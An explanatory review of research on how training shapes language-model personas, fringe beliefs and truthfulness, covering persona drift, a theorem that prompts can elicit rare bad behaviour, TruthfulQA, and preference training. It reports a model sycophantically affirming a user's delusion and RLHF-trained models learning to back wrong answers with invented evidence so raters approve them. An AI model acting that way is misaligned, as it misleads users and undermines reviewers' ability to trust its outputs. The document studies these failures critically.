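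Studies of networks' internal workings also suggest that training leaves earlier abilities in place. *TuCo* (2025) summarises experiments by Jain and colleagues on artificial tasks, which found that further training put a "wrapper" around existing abilities, usually in a small part of the network. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity corresponding to four traits, including sycophancy and an "evil" persona. They could already extract some of these directions after 0.22% of the model's first stage of training. Adding one of these early directions to the finished chat model's activity still strengthened the trait.

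In the same study, training on example dialogues weakened only the impolite persona, while the evil and sycophantic ones weakened at the DPO stage. The experiment is good evidence that the finished model can still produce these traits. But it added a direction to the network's activity, which a user can't do by typing, so it doesn't show how easily a question would bring them out.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

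In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that if part of a model's distribution behaves badly and stays sufficiently distinct from the rest, some prompt can make the whole model behave about as badly as that part. This is true however small the part's initial share is. The result's relevance to chatbots depends on how well the proof's assumptions describe them.

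The distribution can always be divided into a worse-behaved part and a better-behaved one, as with the mixture of sources. It is more demanding to assume that the two parts stay distinct however much text has come before, and the worse part must also behave badly after every prompt. Believers in chemtrails fit this poorly, because they write much as meteorologists do on most subjects, and a believer asked for a pasta recipe will usually give a normal one. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such parts from a real model, so they trained separate models as stand-ins, and the results roughly followed the theory.

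The theorem concerns whether a prompt that elicits the fringe view exists, not how often people write one. A model could meet all the theorem's conditions and still tell every gardener and worried parent who asked that contrails are ice crystals. In the paper's analysis of conversations, a model's own sound replies also strengthen its well-behaved part, which makes bad behaviour harder to elicit. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to promise that a model will never voice a fringe view, but it doesn't help much in predicting what ordinary users will get.

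The proof also assumes that a prompt changes only the weights of the parts, not their content. Preference training can break this assumption because it rewards answers prompt by prompt. With enough training questions in believers' vocabulary, a model may still recognise a believer's question but answer with the ice-crystal explanation. The theorem would then apply only to any remaining bad behaviour, and there might be none on this subject. But no developer can train on every prompt, so the result again depends on how the training generalises.

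Wolf and colleagues report a less reassuring measurement. They estimated, on a logarithmic scale, how much evidence each sentence of badly behaved text provides for the badly behaved part of the model. The estimate was about five times as large for the chat version of Llama 2 13B as for its base version. A fivefold increase on that scale would turn a likelihood ratio of 1.5 into about 7.6. One possible reason is that a polite model gives rude text a very low probability, so such text is stronger evidence when it appears. The researchers conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but more distinct.

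### The Assistant Axis and persona drift

The persona selection model treats the Assistant as one character among many a network can write. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models stay in that character. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

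The researchers told each model to play 275 characters and asked every character the same 240 questions. A grading model removed the answers that weren't in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. It closely resembles the direction along which the characters varied most, with evaluators and consultants near the Assistant's end and bards and ghosts near the other.

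Adding the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of their base versions made the base models continue "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual callings. The Assistant's helpful human traits therefore seem to predate training on dialogues, while its identity as an AI probably came later.

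To study drift, the researchers had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them close, while personal disclosures, questions about inner experience and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away.

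The latest message mattered most, although the word "drift" suggests a slow build-up. Its content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This only partly fits the arithmetic of cues, in which old evidence keeps its full weight. However, each message also reflects the conversation before it.

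None of these conversations was about a conspiracy theory, and the axis measures distance from the Assistant rather than closeness to a believer. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. Still, the results suggest which chemtrail questions may be risky. "Why do the trails last for hours?" resembles the technical questions that kept models in character. "My son has been coughing since the spraying started, and nobody will listen to me" is also an emotional disclosure, and may move a model further from the Assistant than its vocabulary alone would.

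One of the study's cases involves a false belief. A user told Qwen 3 32B that the model was doing more than pattern matching. The model hedged at first, but its replies moved away from the Assistant persona as the user kept objecting. When the user mentioned worried relatives, it answered, "You're not losing touch with reality," and later called the user a pioneer. Lu and colleagues interpret these replies as sycophantic, so the case may combine drift with a habit of agreeing, and a single conversation isn't enough to tell the two apart.

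They also tested a way to prevent drift, called activation capping. It leaves an activation alone if its position on the axis is at or above a threshold, and otherwise raises it to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v to an activation at position 2 and nothing to one at position 7. The researchers set τ near the typical value for the Assistant and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

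In a replay of the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion. Scores on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The user's messages were fixed, so the replay doesn't show how a real person would have responded to the more cautious replies.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) suggests how such interventions relate to the way cues add up. In its model, examples in a prompt act as evidence, and adding a direction to the activations shifts the network's current belief. The behavior of Llama 3.1 8B followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, and steering moved the curve. A cap is stronger than a single shift of this kind because it applies at every token, however much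 evidence for another voice has accumulated.

Lu and colleagues' three target models were open models without reasoning training, and none was at the frontier. Newer evidence suggests that other models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in identity and register. Neither model family nor reasoning training predicted how much a model drifted. Condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the drift, but an intervention the paper calls a single-shot anchor largely restored the Assistant's usual register. The coding conversations that looked stable in Lu and colleagues' study may have been too short to show drift.

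### Training that makes other views hard to reach

Dierking and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which training made a model unable to express a view even when told to. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, along one of six dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism.

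For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family life, which they had left out of training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 after supervised training. A model counts as following instructions on a question only if it gives the answer for whichever side it is told to take. For example, it must give the individualist answer when told to be individualist and the collectivist answer when told to be collectivist.

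| Share of new questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first row shows default collapse, and the second shows a loss of in-context steerability. Both effects were almost as strong on work and family questions as on the other subjects, so the models had learned to favour a value across subjects.

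A model's default can collapse to one side without much loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini trained with DPO had an almost completely one-sided default at every β tested. At β = 2, it still followed instructions towards both sides on more than 80% of questions, but at β = 0.05 it did so on less than 25%. (These values are converted to the β used here.) With Llama 3.1 and a reward model, the trained side was the default on 57% of questions at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.01.

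Disagreement among raters preserved the minority view only when the raters were nearly evenly divided. The researchers simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. At the lowest β, the model gave the trained default on 93% of questions with a 75 to 25 split, about the same as with unanimous raters (92%), and on 70% with a 55 to 45 split. Each question had only one recorded preference, so the reward model's training data did not show the split on any single question. With a 75 to 25 split, the reward model learned to favour the majority's side on almost every question.

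### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer but give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To tell them apart, they gave the model a description of one side and asked which answer matched it, not which answer it would choose. Recognition and steerability fell together, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. They conclude that "can't" failures are more common.

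They then trained the one-sided Llama models on these recognition questions alone. After a few updates, the models again followed instructions to take either side, while mostly keeping their trained default. In the terms used for cues, the starting odds stayed low but the instruction regained its effect, so the two can change independently. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

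The "can't" label is open to doubt. A model guessing at random would pass the recognition test on 25% of questions, because it has to match both descriptions correctly. The trained models passed on 11%. A score below chance suggests that they often picked the trained answer out of habit, whatever the question was, rather than because they lacked knowledge. On US political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

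The models' longer answers also suggest that they retained the knowledge. Near the end of training, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. But when the researchers removed the answer options and told it to argue for the other side, its answers still leaned toward that side. They averaged 5.1 at the end of training, down from 6.3 before it, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. The rapid recovery is further evidence that the knowledge remained, since a few updates are more likely to uncover an ability than to create one.

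### Setting the mix of views directly

Restoring steerability leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer specifies how often each view should appear. If q is this target and p is the model's actual mix of views, the method adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

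The number λ sets the price of departing from the target. At the optimum, the share of each view s is a compromise between the share it would get from ordinary preference training, p₀(s), and its target share:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_0(s)^{1-a}\; q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\beta + \lambda}$$

The mix of answers within each view stays the same as under ordinary training. Suppose ordinary training would give a view 0.1% of answers and the target is an even split. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the view gets about 3%. At β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the settings in the researchers' experiments, it gets about 48%.

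In practice, one grading model identifies which prompts involve the chosen value and then rates the view each answer expresses. The method compares the mix of views across all these prompts with the target. A model could therefore meet the target while giving a one-sided answer to every question, as long as the side varied between questions.

The researchers tried the method twice on a version of Llama 3 8B, each time rewarding one side of one value and setting a target mix of sides for another. In one run, the rewarded side's default probability rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence between the actual and target mixes for the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The results are promising but preliminary, and they don't show whether the method preserves steerability.

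Under this formula, if a developer set the target share of a false belief such as the chemtrails theory to zero, any use of it would incur an infinite penalty, and the optimum would give it a probability of exactly zero. This would remove the theory in the strict sense, but only on the prompts that the penalty covered. The working version avoids infinite penalties by adding a small amount to every target share, so the target for the theory would again be a low rate instead of zero.

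### From values to false beliefs

Dierking and colleagues deliberately chose questions without a correct answer, such as whether a planned trip is better than an open itinerary, so their results may not carry over to chemtrails. A claim about aircraft trails is connected to much else that a model has learned, such as how water vapour freezes and what jet fuel contains. Rejecting the chemtrails theory is consistent with that knowledge, so training a model to reject it may need less pressure and do less damage to other abilities.

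The training data would probably differ too, because the experiments always rewarded the same side and included no requests to describe the other. A developer who wants a model to correct false premises can also train it on historians' questions about what believers think. These examples would give the model practice in recognising the believers' position, much as recognition training did, without rewarding it for endorsing that position.

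Losing the fringe voice completely could make a model worse at rejecting a fringe framing. A model that could no longer identify the answer a believer would give might also fail to detect a believer's premise in a question, especially when the question lacks the usual vocabulary. It would then still explain by default that contrails are ice, but miss the assumption in "Which agency pays for the aerosol programme over my county?"

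If a model could no longer be steered, a collectivist user would lose a usable answer and the novelist would lose a convincing monologue, but nobody is worse off if a sincere question in believers' wording doesn't get a believer's answer. The experiments tested only explicit instructions, including one to follow the stated principle "without exception", so they provide little evidence about the effect of such incidental wording.

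### Loosely held or hard to reach

Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained models that kept to one side even when directly ordered to switch. Much of this difference probably comes from how the models were trained. Developers train chat models on a huge variety of requests, many of which call for other voices. Dierking and colleagues used a few hundred questions per value, all in the same format and all with the same side rewarded. Their results show that narrow training can fix a model to one side, but they are a poor guide to how strongly ordinary training does this to chat models.

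The two studies also used different tests. Lu and colleagues studied prose over many turns, which gives a model room to change its voice. The largest losses in the other study came when models had to choose between two letters, and those models could still argue in prose for the side that training had opposed. The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both fit the view that training makes a voice rare without removing it.

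This still leaves open how rare the voice stays once a user's wording invites it. A direct test would compare one open model before and after preference training. Researchers would ask both versions about aircraft trails with zero, one, two and four cues in the user's message, then plot the log odds of a fringe answer against the number of cues. A lower line with the same slope would mean training had changed only the starting odds, while a flatter line would mean it had weakened the cues' effect. Because the model is open, they could compute the probabilities of sample answers directly instead of waiting for a one-in-a-million reply.

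## When the majority is wrong or the unusual claim is right

A model can resist every slanted wording of a question and still give a wrong answer. Until the 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A chatbot trained on their writing and their ratings would have told everyone the same, including a patient who correctly insisted that the cause was a germ. The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and they received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

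A model resists a framing when its answers stay consistent however the question is worded. On chemtrails, the answer that ignores the believers' wording is also true. But a model can resist a framing and still be wrong when most people repeat an error, or when a claim that sounds like a conspiracy theory is correct.

### Errors that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The questions are meant to catch imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because people often write them. A better text predictor should be more likely to repeat these mistakes, since its corpus contains them. It would make fewer mistakes that come from failing to learn something from the corpus, such as multiplication. GPT-3, for example, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123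 (the correct answer is 152,643).

The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions. One human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, was truthful on 94%. The model's answers were both truthful and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for the participant.

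Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to a question about what happens if you smash a mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, because irrelevant answers from small models are rarely false. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between prepared answers, and they did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception. Imitation therefore explains the result fairly well. GPT-3's own score needs more caution, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions after testing them on GPT-3 and finding that it tended to get them wrong.

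Most of these misconceptions are common rather than fringe, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. But a few questions also contain a cue in their wording. When asked "Who really caused 9/11?", GPT-3 answered that the US government did, and people who doubt the official account are especially likely to include "really" in that question. A wrong answer to such a question could come from a common error or from the wording, and the overall score doesn't distinguish the two.

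### Scores after preference training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after preference training. For example, the trained model no longer chose the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI had not checked whether its later training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may have come from training on them.

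On a general knowledge test, the base model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but the match was much poorer after that training. A model can therefore become more accurate about popular errors while its confidence becomes a less reliable sign of whether it is right.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite effect on truthfulness. After they trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters on the general-purpose preferences in HH-RLHF, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. The fall appears to be relative, like the paper's other percentages, so a model that had answered 24% of the questions correctly would have dropped to 18%. Lin and colleagues had found that models of about that size did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, which leaves little accuracy to lose.

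Most of the fall also happened while the models were learning to imitate the preferred answers, before any training on comparisons, so the experiment is weak evidence that training on comparisons spreads popular errors. It better supports the claim that training on preferences collected for general helpfulness doesn't by itself make a model truthful.

By 2025 the trend with size had reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human level. Even base models seem to improve as they grow. One possible reason is that newer corpora contain more articles debunking these misconceptions, perhaps including discussions of TruthfulQA itself. But chat models score well above base models that do equally well on other tests, and the paper attributes most of that difference to later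 training. This comparison is more convincing than GPT-4's result alone because it covers many models, although chat models differ from base models in more than their preference data.

### What a high score measures

*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Safetywashing* (2024) asks whether truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure general ability. The benchmark's creators partly accept this second concern, since knowing facts is an ability, and they describe their test as covering a narrow part of truthfulness.

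A more damaging criticism is that one can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. Turner and Kurzeja showed this for the original multiple-choice version, in which several wrong options were paraphrases of each other. The benchmark's creators replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues then gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negations and hedges. The classifier identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. They also cite a language model that reached 83% from the answers alone.

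Negation was the most useful feature by far. This is partly legitimate, because the truthful reply to a question about a myth often begins with "No". But a model could learn the tone of a debunking instead of the facts. Namjoo and colleagues had a model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer contained the negations and hedges and the true answer was a plain assertion. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full benchmark chose the true answer in only 27% of these pairs. When trained on a cleaned set of 476 pairs instead, it did so in 45%.

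These were small classifiers trained on the benchmark, so the percentages don't describe chatbots. It is still worth checking chatbots for the same habit. A model that has learned to answer startling claims with "No, there is no evidence for that" will do well on a test made of myths but will also reject startling claims that are true.

### When judges correct an error

Preference training corrects a popular error if enough judges know better or can check, and it entrenches the error if too many share it. To see how many is enough, suppose that the reference model gives a popular wrong answer 90% of the time. A share k of the judges knows the right answer and always chooses it. Of the rest, 70% choose the wrong one. The right answer then wins this share of comparisons:

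$$p = k + 0.3\,(1-k)$$

If 20% of the judges know the answer, p is 44%, and at β = 0.1 training reduces the model's rate of right answers from 10% to 1%. If half of them know it, p is 65%, and the trained model gives the right answer 98% of the time. It gives the right answer half the time when about 36% of the judges know it, so well-informed judges can correct an error without being a majority.

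Preference training may do well on many of TruthfulQA's questions because writers often repeat superstitions they don't believe, so the majority view in text differs from the majority view among raters. People often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but few raters would tell a stranger that it's true. The question of what causes ulcers was different in 1980, because hardly any judge knew the answer and looking it up would have confirmed the mistake.

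People who could find the right answer may still lack the time to look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Preference training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but people approved its answers more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The reward model used in training was based on judgements from people who had no time limit, so giving raters more time may not be enough if the reward model learns only what a convincing argument looks like.

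Automatic checking helps only with the errors the check can catch. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that if a program verifies answers and the reward still favours wrong ones, the program was badly specified, whereas a reward learned from preferences may favour wrong answers because raters like them. Wen and colleagues tested a weak check on programming problems, rewarding code that passed the two simplest tests. Correctness again barely rose, and people became worse at spotting faulty programs.

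Developers can make it easier for judges to favour the truth. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer beside the two responses and had to put correctness first, considering length and politeness only to break ties. That audit compared finished models, but the same procedure could supply training data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "unsure", because a forced choice may not express a preference. A rater who has never heard of the ulcer bacterium would then abstain instead of voting for the familiar answer.

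Replacing human annotators with models doesn't remove the difficulty. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that human annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences, and that model judges relied on superficial cues. Giving the judge a reference answer helps only if the answer's source is right. In 1980, the reference answer for the cause of stomach ulcers would have been "stress and acid", and a careful judge would have marked the correct answer wrong.

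### True claims that sound like fringe ones

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. It misled them about their treatment and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. In the 1950s the CIA began MKUltra, a secret programme of experiments in controlling behaviour, which included giving people LSD without their knowledge. Either story would sound like a conspiracy theory if told without names or dates. The MKUltra story even includes a cover-up to explain missing evidence, because the CIA's director ordered the files destroyed in 1973. Surviving financial records and testimony to Congress distinguish it from a theory supported only by the claim that files are missing.

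*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) included both cases among the claims that people judged as true or false in an experiment on persuasion. Other claims it marks as true are that tobacco companies hid evidence of smoking's dangers for decades, and that the US government secretly employed more than 1,600 German scientists after the war, some of them former Nazi leaders. The claims it marks as false include that the Moon landings were staged and that a cure for cancer has been suppressed. The study measured persuasion, but a list like this could also show whether a chatbot separates the true claims from the false ones or dismisses them all.

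One of its "true" items is the claim that over 100 million people in the US were given polio vaccine containing a virus that might cause cancer. Nearly that many people were vaccinated in the relevant years, but common estimates of the number who received a contaminated dose range from 10 to 30 million. A good answer would confirm the contamination and correct the number, since answering only "true" or "false" would mislead.

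Believers also use documented conspiracies as arguments. In an example from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a model arguing for chemtrails cites the Manhattan Project and MKUltra to show that governments can keep large secrets. Both programmes were real, but they are weak evidence for chemtrails, because keeping one secret doesn't show that a government sprayed anything from airliners. Since the argument is so common, the word "MKUltra" probably makes a model more likely to predict fringe text. But if a historian mentions the programme, the model should not answer like a believer or offer a debunking.

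*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes an internal feature in a language model that is active on well-known conspiracy theories and also on widely discussed ideas that are merely unproven, such as sickness from infrasound. If a model used this feature to decide what to reject, it would treat an open question like a refuted one. The finding doesn't show that models do this, or how the feature responds to documented conspiracies.

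A scientific majority can also be wrong without any conspiracy. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor convinced them in the 1960s. A model still shouldn't favour rejected ideas, because Wegener and Marshall are remembered for being right, while few people remember the far larger number of outsiders who were wrong. A good answer in 1930 would have reported that most geologists rejected drift, described the matching fossils and coastlines that supported it, and noted that nobody had a workable mechanism. That answer would have been fair to the evidence even if Wegener had later proved wrong.

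Tests that contain only false claims can't detect a model that rejects too much. All 15 stories in the test by NPR and NewsGuard were false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising claim would have scored perfectly. The same limitation affects experiments on changing people's minds. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short conversations immediately after the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk lowered belief in conspiracy theories about those events. Intervening that early could be very useful, since false theories spread fastest then. But investigators have also established the least by then, and lowering belief is an improvement only if it brings people closer to what the evidence supports.

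### Evidence and register

These cases suggest a standard that doesn't depend on which claims happen to be respectable. An answer about a fact should change when the evidence changes and stay the same when only the register does. If O(w, e) is the odds a model gives a claim under wording w and evidence e, the standard is:

$$O(w,e) = O_{\text{prior}} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{claim true})}{P(e \mid \text{claim false})} \quad \text{for every wording } w$$

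The wording appears on the left but not on the right. A person's vocabulary gives a good deal of evidence about what they have read, but very little about whether a plane flew over a valley.

The standard requires a test with four conditions. One example is the claim that an aircraft released silver iodide, a common cloud-seeding material, over a certain valley on 12 March. The neutral wording is "Did a cloud-seeding aircraft release silver iodide over the valley on 12 March?" The fringe wording is "Were they spraying silver iodide on our valley on 12 March?" The tester asks each question once alone and once with an entry from the state water agency's flight log recording such a flight. The log entry must be the same for both wordings, and each question must be asked in a new conversation every time.

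Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 2%, and the log entry is 200 times more likely to exist if the flight took place than if it didn't. The log entry should then raise the probability to 80%. The table shows what six imaginary models would answer. In the models that respond to wording, the wording multiplies or divides the odds by 60.

| What the model responds to | Neutral, no log | Fringe, no log | Neutral, with log | Fringe, with log |
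|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Register only | 2% | 55% | 2% | 55% |
| Both, believing fringe wording | 2% | 55% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Both, distrusting fringe wording | 2% | 0.03% | 80% | 6% |
| Evidence, but only in neutral wording | 2% | 2% | 80% | 2% |

Only the first model meets the standard. The second would pass any test of resistance to framing, but its answer is fixed, and it would have kept attributing ulcers to acid. The third behaves like a base model that has adopted a believer's voice, and it ignores the document it was given. The fourth reads the log correctly but is too easily convinced. A tester who looked only at the last column might miss this because the answer there is roughly right.

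The fifth model has the debunking habit. Fringe vocabulary makes it more sceptical, and it tells the resident who has the agency's own log that the flight probably never happened. The sixth has a similar fault that is harder to find, because without the log it gives the same answers as the first model. Tests that vary only the wording would therefore rate the two equally.

The user's wording sometimes bears on the evidence when only the user vouches for a document. Someone who talks about "spraying" may be more likely to misread a log or pass on a forged one, so a cautious model might reasonably trust the pasted entry less. A tester can largely avoid this problem by letting the model retrieve the log from the agency's website, so that it doesn't rely on the user. If the gap between the two wordings persists, caution about forgeries doesn't explain it.

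The test also needs a decoy, such as a photograph of white trails over the valley on 12 March. Ordinary air traffic would produce the same picture, so the photograph should barely change the model's answer. A model that jumps to 80% is responding to something that only looks like evidence. Testing a true claim with a document that refutes it would show whether a model can also lower its estimate.

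Real chatbots sometimes fail to change their answers when the evidence changes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake content circulating online. Some gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its findings. This comparison can't show whether a model failed to find the fact check or found it and ignored it. The four-cell test can distinguish these cases because it gives the model the document directly.

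### Disputes over values

A single default answer to a factual question does no harm if it is correct, but in a dispute over values it leaves out people who have made no mistake. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of raters who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, training would produce the direct answer 98% of the time, so the 40% would almost never get what they prefer. Someone in the minority on tone, length and formality would rarely get their preference on any of the three.

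Gârbacea adds that no way of combining preferences is neutral. The argument draws on Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which use numerical scores. But the claim about neutrality doesn't depend on the theorem, because somebody has to choose whose judgements to collect, and existing datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes a model that adapts to each user within shared safety limits.

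Gârbacea describes personalisation as helping minority users without making anyone else worse off. The argument is strong for style and values, such as when a reader wants shorter answers, but much weaker for facts. A personalised chatbot could tell people who believe in chemtrails that they are right without breaking any rule against dangerous content, so safety limits alone would not protect accuracy. Gârbacea names filter bubbles among the risks, and preventing them requires keeping the facts constant while tone, examples and level of detail vary.

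Pluralism about values is also no reason to present settled facts as a debate. If an answer gives equal space to contrails and chemtrails, a reader will reasonably infer that specialists are divided, when they are almost unanimous. The answer could mislead in this way even if every sentence in it were true. When specialists are divided, as they were over the cause of ulcers in the late 1980s, the space each side gets should reflect the strength of its evidence rather than the number of people who believe it.

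Many questions combine facts and values. Whether governments should fund research into reflecting sunlight with airborne particles depends partly on how the particles would affect rainfall, which measurements and models can help establish. It also depends on whether one generation may take such a risk on behalf of the next, and two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about that. A chatbot can give both people the same forecasts, with their uncertainty, and describe the moral positions in terms their holders would accept. If one person asks for the strongest case for a ban and the other for the strongest case for funding, the two replies should be equally well argued and use the same rainfall figures.
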